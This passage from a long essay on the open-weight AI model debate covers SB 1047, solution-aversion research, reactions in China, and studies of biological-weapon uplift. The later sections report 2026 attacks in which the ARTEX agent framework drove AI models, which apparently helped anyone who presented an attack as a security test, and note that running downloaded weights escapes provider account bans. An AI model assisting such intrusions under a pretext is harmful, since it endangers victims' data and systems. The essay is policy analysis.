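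The argument about forks is the best of the four, but it was a prediction, since the project had never tried a filter. Even a removable filter stops people who don't know how to remove it or can't be bothered. The license also restricted the project less than the contributors believed. A program's copyright holders can publish later versions on different terms if they all agree, though everyone keeps their rights to the old copies.

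The argument that a danger is inevitable is a claim about marginal risk, and it can be true of each project separately but false of all of them together. Suppose there are five equally good programs for making deepfakes. Closing one changes nothing, because its users can switch to another, so each team can truthfully say that stopping would be useless. If all five teams stopped, making a deepfake would be much harder. The argument works best when at least one supplier is certain to continue, as Nathan Lambert and others believe is true of open-weight models with hacking skills.

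Widder and colleagues distinguish harm caused by faults in software from harm caused by its use. Openness helps with faults. One participant recalled that someone had hidden a cryptocurrency miner, which secretly uses other people's computers to earn money, inside a closed app built on the same method. Users of an open program can look for hidden code like this, but they can't see what a stranger does with the program, so openness offers no similar protection against misuse.

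The researchers chose an extreme case and warn against generalizing from it to all open source. Some programmers reject this reasoning entirely. Ehmke, a software developer who has campaigned for ethical licenses, asks whether the contributors' justifications are "comforting fictions" that protect technologists from the effects of their work.

### Disliking the remedy

The deepfake developers accepted the problem but rejected the remedies. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay studied people whose dislike of a remedy seems to make them doubt the problem. For instance, a smoker who dreads quitting might decide that the doctor has exaggerated the risk of cancer, even though quitting would be just as unpleasant if the doctor were right.

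*How solution aversion and global warming prescriptions polarize the climate debate* (2014) describes the best-known of Campbell and Kay's four studies. Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement about how much global temperatures would rise, along with a policy for dealing with it. Some read about government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others about a free-market policy, such as new green technology. Campbell and Kay then asked how far the participants believed the forecast. Only 22 percent of Republicans who had read about regulation thought temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55 percent of those who had read about the free market. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

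Another of the studies reversed the politics, finding that supporters of gun control became skeptical about the problem of violent crime when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

Solution aversion is one possible explanation, but distrust of the writer would produce the same percentages. A Republican who reads a forecast followed by a call for a carbon tax might conclude that the writer is a political opponent and trust the forecast less for that reason. That might even be a sensible judgment about the writer's credibility.

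Jin, Fitzsimons and Kay (2025), in *Exploring the counteractive effects of mandating diversity training*, applied the idea to workplaces in four preregistered experiments. People felt more resentment when they recalled or imagined mandatory diversity training than when the training was optional, and this made them more likely to deny that social inequity was a problem. The link was stronger among conservatives. But the mandate also had the opposite effect, because making training compulsory signals that the problem is serious. A legal limit on open weights might likewise lead some engineers to resent it and deny the danger, while convincing others that the government has good reason for concern.

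Other results give less reason to expect that changing the remedy will persuade people. Zhou (2016) gave 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents either one of eight short texts in favor of climate action or a single neutral sentence. The texts connected climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters, and came from either a Republican or a Democrat. None persuaded, and on average their readers became more opposed to government action than people who saw the neutral sentence. This effect was two to three times as large among people who followed politics closely. Each of the nine groups had only about 53 people, so the experiment couldn't reliably show small differences between texts. Zhou measured support for action and certainty, whereas Campbell and Kay measured belief in a forecast.

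The largest test found small effects and no backlash. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Campbell and Kay were among its 25 authors. Six of the strategies changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little by party. The team had earlier repeated the tests of three well-known strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they worked. Given these results, the 33-point difference from 2014 looks too large to expect again, even if the effect is real.

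Nobody seems to have tested solution aversion on open-weight models. To do so, researchers could give every developer the same account of a model's hacking ability, propose a licensing rule in half the copies and public money for defenders in the other half, and then ask how dangerous the model is. Without such a test, the best place to look is the reaction to a real law that many developers hated.

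### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Later versions of the bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open-weight model of that summer, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵, a little over a third of the threshold. The bill therefore would not have covered any existing open-weight model, but it might have covered the next generation.

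A developer of a covered model would have had to protect it from theft, write and follow a safety plan, test for dangerous abilities, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, such as from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage, such as from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

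Developers of open models feared certain clauses above all, and Wiener and other legislators changed most of these between June and August.

| Early version | Why open-model developers feared it | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must be able to shut the model down completely | Nobody can shut down copies that other people have downloaded | The duty covers only copies that the developer controls |
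| The developer answers for modified versions | Strangers could make a safe model dangerous | Anyone who spends $10 million or more on fine-tuning a model becomes responsible for the result |
| The developer must give "reasonable assurance" that the model won't cause critical harm | Nobody can prove that misuse won't happen | The developer must take "reasonable care" |
| False safety certificates count as perjury, a crime | An honest mistake might lead to prison | Legislators removed the criminal penalty |

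The bill's second amendment helped start-ups that adapt other companies' models more than it helped the original developers. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than the $10 million threshold, so Meta would still have been responsible for a version that a criminal had fine-tuned. The "reasonable care" standard reduced this liability but didn't remove it, because a court might decide that a careful company would have kept the weights private. Developers were therefore right to worry that the bill could make them liable for what strangers did with their models.

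Other claims were false. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, circulated a letter saying that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. But the perjury clause applied only to people who knowingly lied to the state, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, listed the jail claim among several misrepresentations of the bill. Some critics said ordinary start-ups would have to comply, although hardly any spend $100 million on training one model. In August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models, but by then the shutdown rule no longer applied to downloaded copies.

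California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, divided both the AI industry and Democrats. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lead to modern AI, supported the bill, as did more than 100 employees of leading AI companies. So did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with it. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

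### Danger or liability?

Some opponents did reject the danger. Yann LeCun of Meta dismissed the bill's concern with existential risk as an illusion. Solution aversion can't explain his opinion, because he held it years before the bill was proposed. In 2019 he published an article telling readers not to fear the Terminator.

| Opponent | Main objection | Did the objection depend on denying the danger? |
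|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | The rules respond to an imaginary threat and would stifle research | Yes |
| Andrew Ng, who founded several AI companies | Builders can't prevent all misuse, so rules should apply to particular uses | No, though Ng has long thought fears of AI exaggerated |
| Fei-Fei Li | The bill would hurt open models, universities and small firms | No |
| OpenAI | The federal government should make such rules, not one state | No |
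| Governor Newsom | A model's size is a poor guide to its danger | No |

Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, which is an argument that the bill covered too little. A politician has reasons to sound concerned while siding with industry, so the message is weak evidence of what he believed, and later events are stronger evidence.

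Newsom asked a group of experts co-led by Li for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended making companies disclose more about their safety work. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Like SB 1047, it addresses catastrophic harm, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But it doesn't require a shutdown switch or forbid the release of a dangerous model, and a company can give its weights away and still comply. Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called it a positive step.

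The alleged danger hardly changed between the two bills, but the burden on developers fell sharply and much of the opposition disappeared. This suggests that most large opponents had objected to liability and control over release. It doesn't show that they took the danger seriously, because they may have accepted a lenient law to prevent a strict one.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Federal politicians were more interested in blocking state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. By October 2026 the White House's testing framework was still voluntary, and Congress had not chosen between rival bills.

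### Openness as a national cause

Dean Ball had been one of the best-known critics of SB 1047. By July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 he criticized open-weight models on X. Bedor quotes him as writing that a world dominated by such models might end in "full AI communism", with AI as a public good instead of a market product. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that he also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow progress, presumably because companies would invest less in training if their customers could get similar models for free.

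This argument was about who would pay for AI, not about hackers or viruses. But it appeared in the same week as reports of a possible ban on Chinese models, and people took the two as one campaign. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, replied, "What a stupid thing to say." Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump asking him not to cut off the open models they relied on. Bedor answered the communism remark with mock horror at the thought of free AI for everyone, and noted that commercial software, including OpenAI's, depends on open-source code.

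Bedor also asked what would make a model Chinese. An American company might fine-tune a Chinese model, and American labs said that Chinese developers had copied American models by distillation. A rule against Chinese models would have to specify how much fine-tuning or distillation changes whether a model counts as Chinese. Many American developers, though, cared less about a model's nationality than about being able to run it.

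Chinese leaders have made openness part of national policy. The day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that open-source AI was a "historic opportunity". ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI* translates a *Beijing Cultural Review* editorial that contrasts AI development under runaway American capital with DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach, which is based on open source. In this account, publishing weights shows what kind of country China is.

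*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes how a Chinese engineer connected this to his own work. Liu Shengyu writes kernels (small, fast programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip) for DeepSeek. On 13 September he published an essay on his personal blog about two futures. In one, which he called communism, AI makes everyone better off. In the other, which he named after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies keep the best AI and everyone else has only weak versions. Ball had used "communism" to warn about open models, but Liu used it for what he hoped they would bring.

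Liu wrote that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone. "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that," he added. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, a comparison Zhang calls abhorrent. Liu said he joined DeepSeek and stayed there because he feared Anthropic having that control.

Liu thought AI could do harm. He expected it to match his own skill within a year, and said he kept working because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped. The makers of the deepfake program had said much the same. He worried mainly about concentrated power. When a company he suspected of wanting that power warned that open weights were dangerous, he took the warning as another reason to publish them.

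The essay spread widely, and several Chinese news outlets covered it sympathetically. Zhang found overwhelming support on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two sites where Chinese technical workers gather. Commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and Amodei's talk of major risks alarmist. People who dislike a viral post often say nothing, and Liu mentioned the censors, so the comments can't show what most Chinese engineers think. DeepSeek neither endorsed the essay nor asked Liu to remove it.

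Zhang attributes the anger partly to the remedies Amodei proposes alongside his warnings. Amodei thinks democracies should lead in AI because it may bring enormous power, so he supports keeping advanced chips out of China. When Zhang summarized this reasoning to a Chinese acquaintance at a conference in Seoul, the acquaintance found it almost too simple to believe. According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing tend to look for a coordinated plot behind such views. Chinese engineers believed until recently that they and their American counterparts wanted the same things, and they are furious to find that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new cold war.

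An engineer in Hangzhou would see Amodei's remedy as a measure against his own country. Solution aversion and ordinary distrust of an opponent would both lead him to doubt the danger more than an American colleague does. The commenters' reactions fit both explanations.

National feeling doesn't always favor release. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 a few weeks before Liu's essay. In July, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, who thought that China might come to judge its strongest models too dangerous to release, as the United States had, especially in open form. Fierce Network reported that China's commerce ministry was considering export controls on model weights, under which foreigners could still use Chinese models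 through their developers' services but could no longer download them.

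## Did better evidence change minds?

People who doubt warnings about AI often say that real demonstrations would persuade them, as the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did. Since 2023, researchers and officials have produced much better evidence about two of the dangers attributed to open-weight models. The evidence on biological weapons has advanced from an experiment with no proper comparison group to randomized laboratory trials, and the evidence on hacking has advanced from test scores to reports of real attacks.

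### The 2023 hackathon

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models...*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model without safeguards would help someone obtain a dangerous virus. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants pretended to be terrorists looking for the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so releasing it would probably not cause a pandemic.

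Participants spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. Meta had trained one to refuse harmful requests, and other developers had fine-tuned the second to answer anything, for about $200. Meta's version refused nearly all the openly malicious requests, while the modified one nearly always tried to help. Nobody ended up with a complete plan, though the researchers thought one person came very close.

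Participants could also search the web, but no group had only a search engine, so the experiment compared a model that refuses with one that doesn't. It could not show whether either was more useful than an ordinary search. The researchers acknowledged that publications already contained the necessary information, but still concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models "will trigger the proliferation" of the ability to obtain such weapons, however good the original safeguards. They wanted the law to hold developers responsible for misuse that caused damage above a set amount.

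In early reactions collected by The Decoder, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, wrote, "This is not good." Yann LeCun thought the risk was overstated and worried more that regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few corporations.

### A blogger checks the footnotes

That autumn, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, partly because they could help people make biological weapons. An anonymous blogger known as 1a3orn checked every citation they gave on biological weapons and published the results as *Propaganda or Science*.

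1a3orn wanted evidence that a model tells people things they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and that missing information is what stops them from building a weapon. The physics of atomic bombs is in textbooks, for example, but hardly anyone can get refined uranium. The citations did badly by this standard. The most-cited experiment, by a team that overlapped with Gopal's, had students question several chatbots, again with no search-only group. Anthropic came closest, because it had said that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone. The company called the effect small but expected it to grow within two or three years. It had published no data, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

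The post also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded many of the organizations involved. 1a3orn suspected that the foundation had either overlooked the missing comparisons or wanted citations to support a ban it already favored. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that some AI researchers shared the post.

One of Gopal's co-authors, posting as a g, agreed in a reply that a search-only group would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. The co-author also accepted that the results did not show that existing open models raised the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models, arguing that they would be useful more as cheap tutors than as stores of facts. The co-author asked whether skeptics would bet that AI would have almost no effect on ordinary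 biology research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different.

Other commenters pointed to a footnote in which Seger and colleagues said they weren't claiming that existing models were already too risky. One complained that open-source developers kept answering claims about future models as if they were about current ones. 1a3orn granted that the post should have paid more attention to this difference, but thought the policy paper moved too easily from distant-future models to near-term rules. A supporter of open source conceded that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" would eventually be a losing argument, and thought the important question was whether AI helped more with weapons than with everything else.

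By the end of the exchange, the two sides largely agreed that there was hardly any evidence on existing models. They still disagreed about a forecast, as did the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied. The secrecy that biosecurity requires made this disagreement harder to settle. Gopal's team withheld the details of what participants had learned, and a g declined to explain in public why manufacturing might be easier than people assume. Both decisions were responsible, but they meant that doubters had to take the other side's word.

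### Controlled studies in 2024

Researchers published the missing comparisons within months. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, had teams of three plan a fictional attack over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. On average, they rated both groups' plans between untenable and problematic.

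OpenAI recruited 100 people for its own study, published in January 2024. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Each did written tasks using either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. OpenAI said these differences might be due to chance. Marcus objected that the company had made its statistical test too strict, and that the results for experts ought to worry people.

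Both studies were small, so they could have missed a modest effect, but they made it hard to keep claiming that chatbots of that generation were a great help to terrorists.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to say what a convincing study would need. They reviewed work on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little research to estimate the marginal risk of open models. They suggested that people had disagreed partly because each study covered different parts of the problem and made different assumptions. Their framework, as summarized in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), has six steps:

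1. Specify the threat, including who the attacker is.
2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the extra risk from releasing weights.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Gopal's team did the first step well and touched on the fourth, but they skipped the second, so the size of the extra risk remained unknown. The RAND and OpenAI studies addressed the second step, but they compared AI only with the internet and did not compare open-weight models with closed ones.

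### Experts lose a test, novices struggle in a laboratory

AI models improved quickly after that. In 2025 Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Virologists with internet access correctly answered 22 percent of the questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts. The same year, RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that earlier assessments had overstated how much hands-on knowledge a person needs to make a biological weapon. Different RAND researchers wrote the 2024 study, so this was a change in what RAND published more than a change of mind.

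A model that answers questions correctly may still not help a beginner. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices took several biology tests, either with AI models or with only the internet. They answered about 5 percent of questions correctly with only the internet and over 17 percent with AI, which is about a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. On the virology test, the novices averaged 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, outscoring Götting's virologists.

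Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then tested the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. The researchers used harmless materials and randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Nobody taught participants how to do the work. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the judges didn't know who had used AI.

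Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who didn't have it (6.6 percent). The models kept recommending the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most. As the weeks passed, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped, while those who had AI became less convinced that it did.

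This result was disappointing for anyone who had expected a large effect, but other figures suggest that AI helped. People with AI got further than those without it on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

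| Study | Who took part | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | 17 people, from beginners to graduate students | A model that refuses and one that doesn't | The modified model helped more |
| RAND, 2024 | Teams of three planners | Internet with and without a chatbot | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Internet with and without GPT-4 | Small gains that might be chance |
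| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | Novices | Internet with and without AI, on a computer | Correct answers rose from about 5 to over 17 percent |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Internet with and without AI, in a laboratory | 5.2 percent finished with AI and 6.6 percent without |

Each side can use the laboratory trial. Doubters can argue that AI models with high test scores gave people almost no help in the lab. Worried readers can reply that so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Reliably detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent success rate would have taken about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had. The models are also well over a year old. Because the companies' filters were off, the AI group resembled people using an open-weight model of the same ability, and open-weight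 models that capable now exist.

The trial provides little evidence about people who already have some training. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the risk depends on whom the tools help most, and OpenAI's 2024 study found tentative signs that experts might gain more than students.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Evidence on hacking arrived faster because it came from real attacks. In late September and early October 2026, seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches. The attackers had used ARTEX, an open-source program published in July that directs AI agents through every stage of a break-in. Its developer said it was meant for authorized security tests. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so whoever runs it has to connect one. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued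 on 13 November, the attackers in South Korea took personal information about some 67,000 people. Other attackers used ARTEX against a backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 3 November of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen more attackers exploiting the many flaws that AI was uncovering. On 24 November the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its explanation that attack software had become cheap to run when "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorized access to models, so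 the explanation covers closed models too.

The NCSC's statement supports both sides of the debate. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting nothing new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also described "an uplift in capability", because the tools work faster, search exhaustively and cost little. Known techniques are much more dangerous when attackers can try them on far more targets. People who measure marginal risk by what a model can do that attackers couldn't do before will therefore find little in these attacks, while those who measure it by the number of victims may find a lot.

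On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had hit government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau named no perpetrators and that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for artificial intelligence. The warning describes how to recognize ARTEX but does not attribute the attacks to any particular AI model.

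### What share depends on open weights?

Nobody has published a figure. The FBI's November alert says that Chinese models are the most common on the attackers' ARTEX systems it describes, and that DeepSeek's small "Flash" models dominate. It attributes this to their balance of ability and price, and to their willingness to help anyone who presents an attack as a security test. These qualities would also attract customers to DeepSeek's paid service, where DeepSeek can monitor users and cut them off. So the popularity of an open-weight model among criminals doesn't show that they needed the weights.

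The security engineer Vehent notes in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026) that nearly every success against AI-assisted attackers since 2024 came from a provider closing their accounts. Open weights can matter because this defense stops working when attackers run a model themselves. The cases differ a good deal in how much they depended on attackers doing so.

| Case | Model | Did the attackers need downloadable weights? |
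|---|---|---|
| Russian hackers against Ukraine, found in June 2025 | Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, through Hugging Face's service | Only indirectly, since Hugging Face could have cut them off |
| Chinese state-sponsored campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025 | Claude, a closed model | No, and Anthropic shut it down |
| China-linked group in hacked cloud accounts, reported by Google | Open-weight models running on the victims' own computers | Yes |
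| South Korean financial institutions, autumn 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek, with GLM-5.3 and Grok in supporting roles | Unclear |
| More than 200 organizations in 11 days, October 2026 | DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model | Unclear, and perhaps only in part |

The last case comes from the security firm CrowdStrike, whose findings Trent (2026) summarizes in *ARTEX at Scale*. Before the autumn, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing work to AI. The groups may also have grown or received new orders, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

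Until closed models become much harder to misuse, no one can attribute most of these attacks to open weights. As long as illegal resellers exist, attackers who lost access to either DeepSeek or the resellers could switch to the other. Investigators could reduce the uncertainty by reporting which model the attackers used in each intrusion, who ran it, and whether any provider had previously blocked them.

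### Who changed their mind?

Few critics of AI warnings had denied that open-weight models could hack, as the response to GLM-5.3 showed, so few needed the autumn attacks to convince them. The attacks are more relevant to the July letter's claim that capable open models help defenders keep up. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet mature. His forecast should count for more than the same forecast from Anthropic, because the NCSC sells no models.

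No prominent signatory of the letter seems to have withdrawn from it. The official warnings gave them little reason to, since the FBI and the NCSC recommended stronger passwords, faster repairs and tighter access, not limits on releasing weights. Vehent took the same approach, accepting that nobody can control open weights and spending the rest of his article advising defenders.

The clearest change came from ARTEX's developer, known as Autumn-27, who removed the program from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then others had copied it, and a commercial version was on sale. In early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet. The developer may have acted out of conscience or fear of prosecution, but the removal came too late to have much effect. People who warn about open weights say the same will happen when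 a developer regrets releasing a model.

People moved closer together on biology in 2023, when a g gave up a claim about existing models and 1a3orn accepted part of the criticism. Better experiments have since replaced the ones they argued about. But testing last year's models doesn't settle the forecast about next year's, which was always the main disagreement.

### The false-alarm effect

If people stop listening to warnings when nothing happens, the early claims about biology may have made the later reports about hacking less persuasive. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would soon receive an electric shock, then told them it was cancelled. When he threatened them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. Breznitz argued that every false alarm makes a warning system less credible, so people pay less attention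 to the next alarm and become less willing to protect themselves.

Tornadoes provide the best test outside the laboratory, because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, even though they were not aware that their county had more.

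Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion from four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The local false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to do so. Simmons and Sutter's finding deserves more weight because it is based on deaths rather than on what people say they do. But places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as having weaker houses, and Simmons and Sutter could account for only some of these differences.

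In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), people used forecasts to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. They trusted the forecasts less when there were many false alarms. Giving them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than modestly reducing the number of false alarms did. This matters for rare disasters, because a sensible warning will usually turn out to be "false". If an institute warns whenever it estimates a 10 percent chance that a release will lead to a serious attack within a year, and its estimates are accurate, no serious attack will follow about nine in ten of its warnings. People who know the percentage can tell that the institute is doing its job, while people who heard only "dangerous" will conclude that it keeps getting things wrong.

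### Did the early warnings cost the later ones an audience?

Unlike tornado warnings, warnings about AI rarely name a place and a time, so it is hard to tell when one was wrong. Dario Amodei came close to naming a time in the summer of 2023, when he told Congress of "a substantial risk" that in two or three years AI could supply all the missing steps for a large biological attack. That period ended in mid-2026. The novices in Hong's trial still failed almost completely in the summer of 2025, and nobody has publicly reported such an attack. But Amodei had made the forecast conditional on companies not adding safeguards, and several have since added them. Nobody has published a comparable trial of the 2026 models either. His warning remains unconfirmed, and people who already distrusted Anthropic will probably remember it as a false alarm.

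Some journalists went further than the researchers. Vox said in a headline that ChatGPT "could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy", as cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*. Trials from 2024 and 2026 contradict that claim for the chatbots of the time. A programmer who saw the headline and later read about the trials would be right to trust the next such headline less.

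The early overstatement probably did some damage, mostly to warnings that outsiders can't check. Critics still bring up GPT-2, and the missing search-only group gave skeptics a fair reason to ask what else the biosecurity researchers had left out. But the damage seems to have been limited. Some of the same companies made the 2026 claims about hacking, and developers largely believed them once others had repeated the tests, which is hard to explain if people had stopped listening to the companies altogether. The Mythos warning was also received far more respectfully than the GPT-2 one, even though the biology dispute came between them.

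This judgment depends on a few visible reactions, and the people who doubted the early warnings may simply have distrusted AI companies all along. To separate the effect of failed warnings from that of existing distrust, a researcher could show several hundred developers the same accurate summary of the autumn attacks. Beforehand, a random third would read about a warning that evidence failed to support, such as the one from the 2023 hackathon. Another third would read about one that came true, such as Anthropic's forecast that hacking skills like Mythos's would soon spread. The rest would read about neither. If failed warnings lead people to discount later evidence, the first group should rate the danger lowest, even among developers who trusted AI companies at the start. If the first group differs from the others only among developers who were already suspicious, those developers are mainly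 using the old warnings to justify what they would have believed anyway.

Behavior would be stronger evidence than ratings, as it is with tornadoes. The NCSC and the FBI have told organizations which weaknesses to repair. Researchers could scan the internet to see how quickly each organization made the repairs, and ask its security chief which earlier AI warnings they regarded as hype. If the false-alarm effect applies here, the organizations whose chiefs regarded the most warnings as hype should be the slowest to make repairs, after allowing for size and budget.

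## When have technical communities accepted limits?

Programmers and scientists who value openness have sometimes agreed to withhold information or stop an experiment, and have occasionally proposed doing so themselves. Examples come from software security, biology, and work on open-weight models.

### Software flaws and the deadline

Publishing a software flaw as soon as it is found warns users and attackers alike. Telling only the software's maker gives the company time to write a fix, but also lets it do nothing. In the early 1990s many security researchers complained that companies ignored their reports for months. In 1993 some of them started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could publish the full details of a flaw. They argued that companies fixed their software only when embarrassed into it.

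Companies saw publishing attack code as reckless. In October 2001, after the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server software, Microsoft's Scott Culp published an essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, which blamed people who released such code. Critics replied that a company with faulty products had an obvious reason to want less discussion of their flaws. Anthropic's critics made a similar complaint 25 years later.

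Security researchers helped write a compromise on when to publish software flaws. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave companies five working days to answer a report, with more time if they stayed in touch. The same year CERT, a center that coordinates responses to security problems, announced that it would normally publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not a fix existed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in everyone's software, set a 90-day deadline in 2014. In 2010 Microsoft replaced the phrase "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible, with "coordinated disclosure".

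In a 2016 survey by a group that the US Commerce Department had convened, 92 percent of security researchers said they generally coordinated with companies in some way. Researchers who cooperate were probably more likely to answer, but the norm is clearly widespread. Project Zero reported in 2019 that companies had fixed 95.8 percent of the flaws it found before its deadline. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that publishing a flaw made a company almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment, so the researchers on Bugtraq had been right that pressure leads to faster fixes.

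The researchers delayed publication but kept the right to publish eventually. The delay also had a visible purpose, since the company was supposed to be fixing the flaw in the meantime.

### The recombinant DNA pause

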